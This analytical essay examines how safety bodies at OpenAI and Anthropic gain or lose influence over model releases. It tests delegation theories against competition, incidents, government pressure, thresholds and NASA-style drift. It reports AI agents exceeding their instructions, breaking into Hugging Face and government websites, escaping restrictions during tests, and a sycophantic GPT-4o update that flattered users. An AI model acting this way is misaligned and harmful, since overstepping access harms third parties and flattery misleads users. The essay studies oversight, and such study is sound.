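If safety staff gained influence by agreeing and lost it by objecting (prediction 1), those at OpenAI should have gained some by going along with the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI did promise them more time, but a year later some of its testers still complained of having only days. The events of summer 2026 don't fit the prediction either. If safety staff were behind the delay to Astra, that objection should have lost them a lot of influence and made management harder to persuade. Instead, management held back GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, over concerns that Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes to the company's own researchers. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also met no pushback despite its many requests, but it can insist on them, so its experience is a poor test of how management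 treats advice.

It is too early to tell whether end states are permanent (prediction 2). *Power Dynamics in Organizations* sets no maximum length for the period of give and take, so a safety body that still has some influence after fifty releases would be consistent with the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) lost its guaranteed notice of releases in February 2026 and gained the right to call for outside reviews in April. The trustees did not have full influence before February and still had some between February and April, so this apparent recovery does not show that an end state can be reversed.

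The evidence on declining autonomy (prediction 3) is mixed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) lost several powers without any known failure on his part, which fits the prediction, although the company gave other reasons for the change. The SSC, which used to make recommendations, gained the power to halt a release. Lipnowski and Ramos's model allows for temporary gains, so the SSC's new power doesn't refute it yet. Testing time at OpenAI fell sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but has shown no clear trend since.

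Fluctuation (prediction 4) comes closest to the overall pattern. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns and fired three safety researchers within about a week, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause nine months before it paused. But Rantakari predicts small adjustments that depend on an adviser's candor, and these were large changes. No safety body is publicly known to have gained influence by admitting that its argument for a delay was weak, so nothing shows that Rantakari's mechanism produced the pattern.

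Anthropic and OpenAI have very different safety bodies (prediction 5), but the known reasons have little to do with which company happened to build risky models first. OpenAI began as a charity, so two attorneys general could demand a committee with the right to halt releases. Two companies are also too few to separate the effect of luck from the effects of their other differences.

### Competition

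Anthropic's own leaders have given the competition explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when the company dropped its commitment to pause, an executive told *TIME* that Anthropic saw little point in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The *Wall Street Journal* also attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

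Both of the remaining duties to delay in Anthropic's policy depend on what its rivals do. This supports the competition explanation, even though companies have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals.

Competition is less useful for explaining individual releases. OpenAI held back Astra just after Anthropic had refused to slow down. Anthropic paused its own releases in November 2026, just after Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. If competition from close rivals reliably weakened safety bodies' influence, both companies would probably have hurried their releases instead.

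Rivals can also raise each other's standards. Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund welcome a clause in the current RSP that has the same aim. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's precautions work better than its own, it must make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

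The best data on whether companies keep their safety promises don't support a simple version of the competition explanation either, under which the companies leading the race should do worst. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on commitments they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, with at least 60% each.

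Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the scores rely on public information, and companies may score higher partly because they publish more. The scores also don't measure whether managers listened to safety staff. Staffing figures might help, but Kolter's estimate of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI is a single figure, so it can't show whether the teams grew or shrank as rivals caught up.

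### Incidents

In the ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, it paused training twice, delayed one model and held back another. The second pause came in September, after the company disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the following week.

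OpenAI's own explanation is less clear. In August, it gave the break-in as one of its reasons for slowing down, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A company under investigation has some reason to present its caution as planned. The timing still suggests that the incident mattered a lot, and Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) linked the company's caution over Astra's release to the break-in.

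Anthropic's behavior fits this explanation less well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Yet it didn't pause its releases until November. Publicity may explain the difference, since Hugging Face had itself announced the attack and state officials soon began questioning OpenAI.

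OpenAI's October dismissals also show that incidents don't help all safety staff equally. The break-in made the three researchers' work more urgent, but it didn't protect their jobs.

### Government pressure

Government pressure clearly explains why, in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Neither decision depended on trust that a safety body had earned over earlier releases. In the Fable 5 case, the National Security Agency seems to have had more influence than CAISI, which had spent nearly two years testing models. Two attorneys general also secured legal protection for the SSC's powers, which good advice alone would hardly have achieved.

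The explanation works less well for Astra, because OpenAI volunteered its plans to the White House. The evidence from GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous. The day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend a White House meeting, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. The company had a good reason to look responsible that week, but the model's poor test results would have been enough reason to delay it.

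### Thresholds set in advance

Claude Opus 4 is the best case for the idea that influence grows as models cross thresholds set in advance. Anthropic prepared stricter safeguards and had them in place by the release. Astra also fits, because Axios traced the duty to slow it down to a framework that OpenAI first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking skills.

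But Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. For biological weapons, even a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether its models had crossed the threshold, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Whether a company can provide the required safeguards also matters. Anthropic was able to do so for Opus 4. But it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible", and it rewrote the policy before its models reached the thresholds that might have required such protection. A threshold therefore seems to strengthen a safety body only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it and can provide the safeguards it requires. Thresholds don't explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, since the reasons OpenAI gave were about the model's behavior.

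### Gradual drift, at NASA and at AI companies

The evidence for gradual drift is strongest outside AI. Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Challenger was lost because of damage to the seals in its booster rockets, and Columbia because foam broke off its fuel tank. Engineers had seen both faults many times before. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, people at NASA came to see the faults as acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. NASA always halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones. Its safety staff couldn't challenge the engineers' judgement because they relied on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run their own tests.

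The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which Vaughan helped to research, describes how NASA's safety offices gained influence after accidents and then lost it. Congress made NASA create separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the offices' funding was tied to the programs they oversaw. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA set up the office without that authority. In 1996, NASA moved much of the responsibility for safety to a private company under a new contract and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Three years later, a review team warned that the shuttle program was using its past success to justify more risk.

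AI companies show some of the same signs. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw AI agents breaking out of their restrictions, and the tests continued. At Anthropic, changing the rules has become routine. The changelog in its current policy lists four versions in the first 29 months, then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

Some of the changes went the other way, however. One of those five versions gave the LTBT its right to call for reviews. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model with High cybersecurity capability. If drift were the explanation, we would expect those safeguards to have weakened, at least until the Hugging Face incident.

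Drift and incidents may also form a cycle, as they did at NASA. If so, the gains of 2026 will fade during the next quiet period, even if nobody decides to reverse them. A formal veto might slow this. In 2002, a task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" needed to approve a shuttle launch. The Columbia board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. The SSC can already stop a release, but like NASA's safety staff, it seems to lack the means to run its own tests.

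### Where the delegation models fit badly

The models have one principal and one agent, but an AI company's safety staff answer to several people who may disagree. A researcher who raises an objection might lose influence with a product manager but gain it with the SSC. Management can also compare advice from several sources, including its own testers, outside evaluators and government institutes, so each adviser benefits less from knowing more than management does.

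Resignations also work differently at AI companies than in Li and colleagues' early draft, where either side can leave and both then get nothing. An AI company can hire a replacement, and the person who leaves can join a rival or speak publicly. Rosie Campbell and Mira Murati both testified about OpenAI's safety reviews after leaving the company. Managers may listen to an adviser partly because they fear what she might say later. That would give her influence they never promised her and can't easily take away.

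People who change employers can also take their reputations with them, whereas in the models an agent earns influence only through past dealings with the same principal. Paul Christiano, for example, built his standing elsewhere before returning to OpenAI as a member of the SSC. Most staff who leave, though, probably lose whatever influence their managers had promised them.

Rare but enormous harms cause a more serious problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that each release the safety body objects to has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and that a delay costing $50 million would prevent it. The expected damage is $100 million, so each delay is worth it. But if management overrules twenty such objections in a row, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong. Management will then have saved $1 billion and may conclude that the safety body was too cautious, even though every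 objection was sound.

This resembles drift more than repeated delegation, because the safety body loses influence when managers draw the wrong lesson from their luck. In *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, both sides know the odds and the payoffs, and the principal reduces the agent's influence to keep the agent honest.

Nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. He and colleagues show that if a principal doesn't know how likely each case is and doesn't randomize, her choice essentially comes down to giving the agent full discretion or fixing the decision in advance. AI companies have tried something close to both, with automatic halts in some policies and executive judgement in others. But even this model assumes that the principal knows the full range of possible cases, and people disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be.

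The models also hold each side's preferences fixed. But by September 2026, Sam Altman had joined other company leaders in calling for a slowdown, so he may have come to want more of the delays that his safety staff want.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of the explanations can be true at once. For example, a close rival can make a release so valuable that management breaks its promise to a safety body, and competition then works through repeated delegation. But the explanations make different predictions in some situations.

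| Situation | If repeated delegation is right | If a rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A safety body approves several models on time, then objects to one | Management takes the objection more seriously | Drift: management takes it less seriously, because the earlier releases went well |
| The nearest rival falls far behind | The body's influence doesn't change | Competition: its influence grows, whatever it has recommended |
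| A year passes without a visible failure | The body's influence depends on what it recommended | Incidents: its influence shrinks, whatever it recommended |
| A model crosses a threshold while the public and the government are paying little attention | Management's response depends on the body's past advice | Thresholds: the company delays the model, whatever the body advised before |
| A new person takes over the safety body | The successor has to build influence from scratch | Drift: the successor inherits the company's lower standards |

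The first situation is the most useful because the two explanations predict opposite results. It would also be fairly easy to study if companies published a dated list of their safety bodies' recommendations and management's responses.

Another test is whether management pays more or less attention to a safety body after overriding it. There is one partial example, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off in a planned GPT-4o update. OpenAI released the update anyway because automated tests and a small user trial had gone well. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

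OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. Seventeen months later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. So OpenAI seems to have paid more attention to such warnings after ignoring one, as the incident explanation predicts.

The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 testers were experienced model designers rather than a safety body, and because formal test results supported the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The harm from the 2025 update was also obvious within days. If it had been slower or less visible, OpenAI might have concluded that its measurements were more reliable than its testers.
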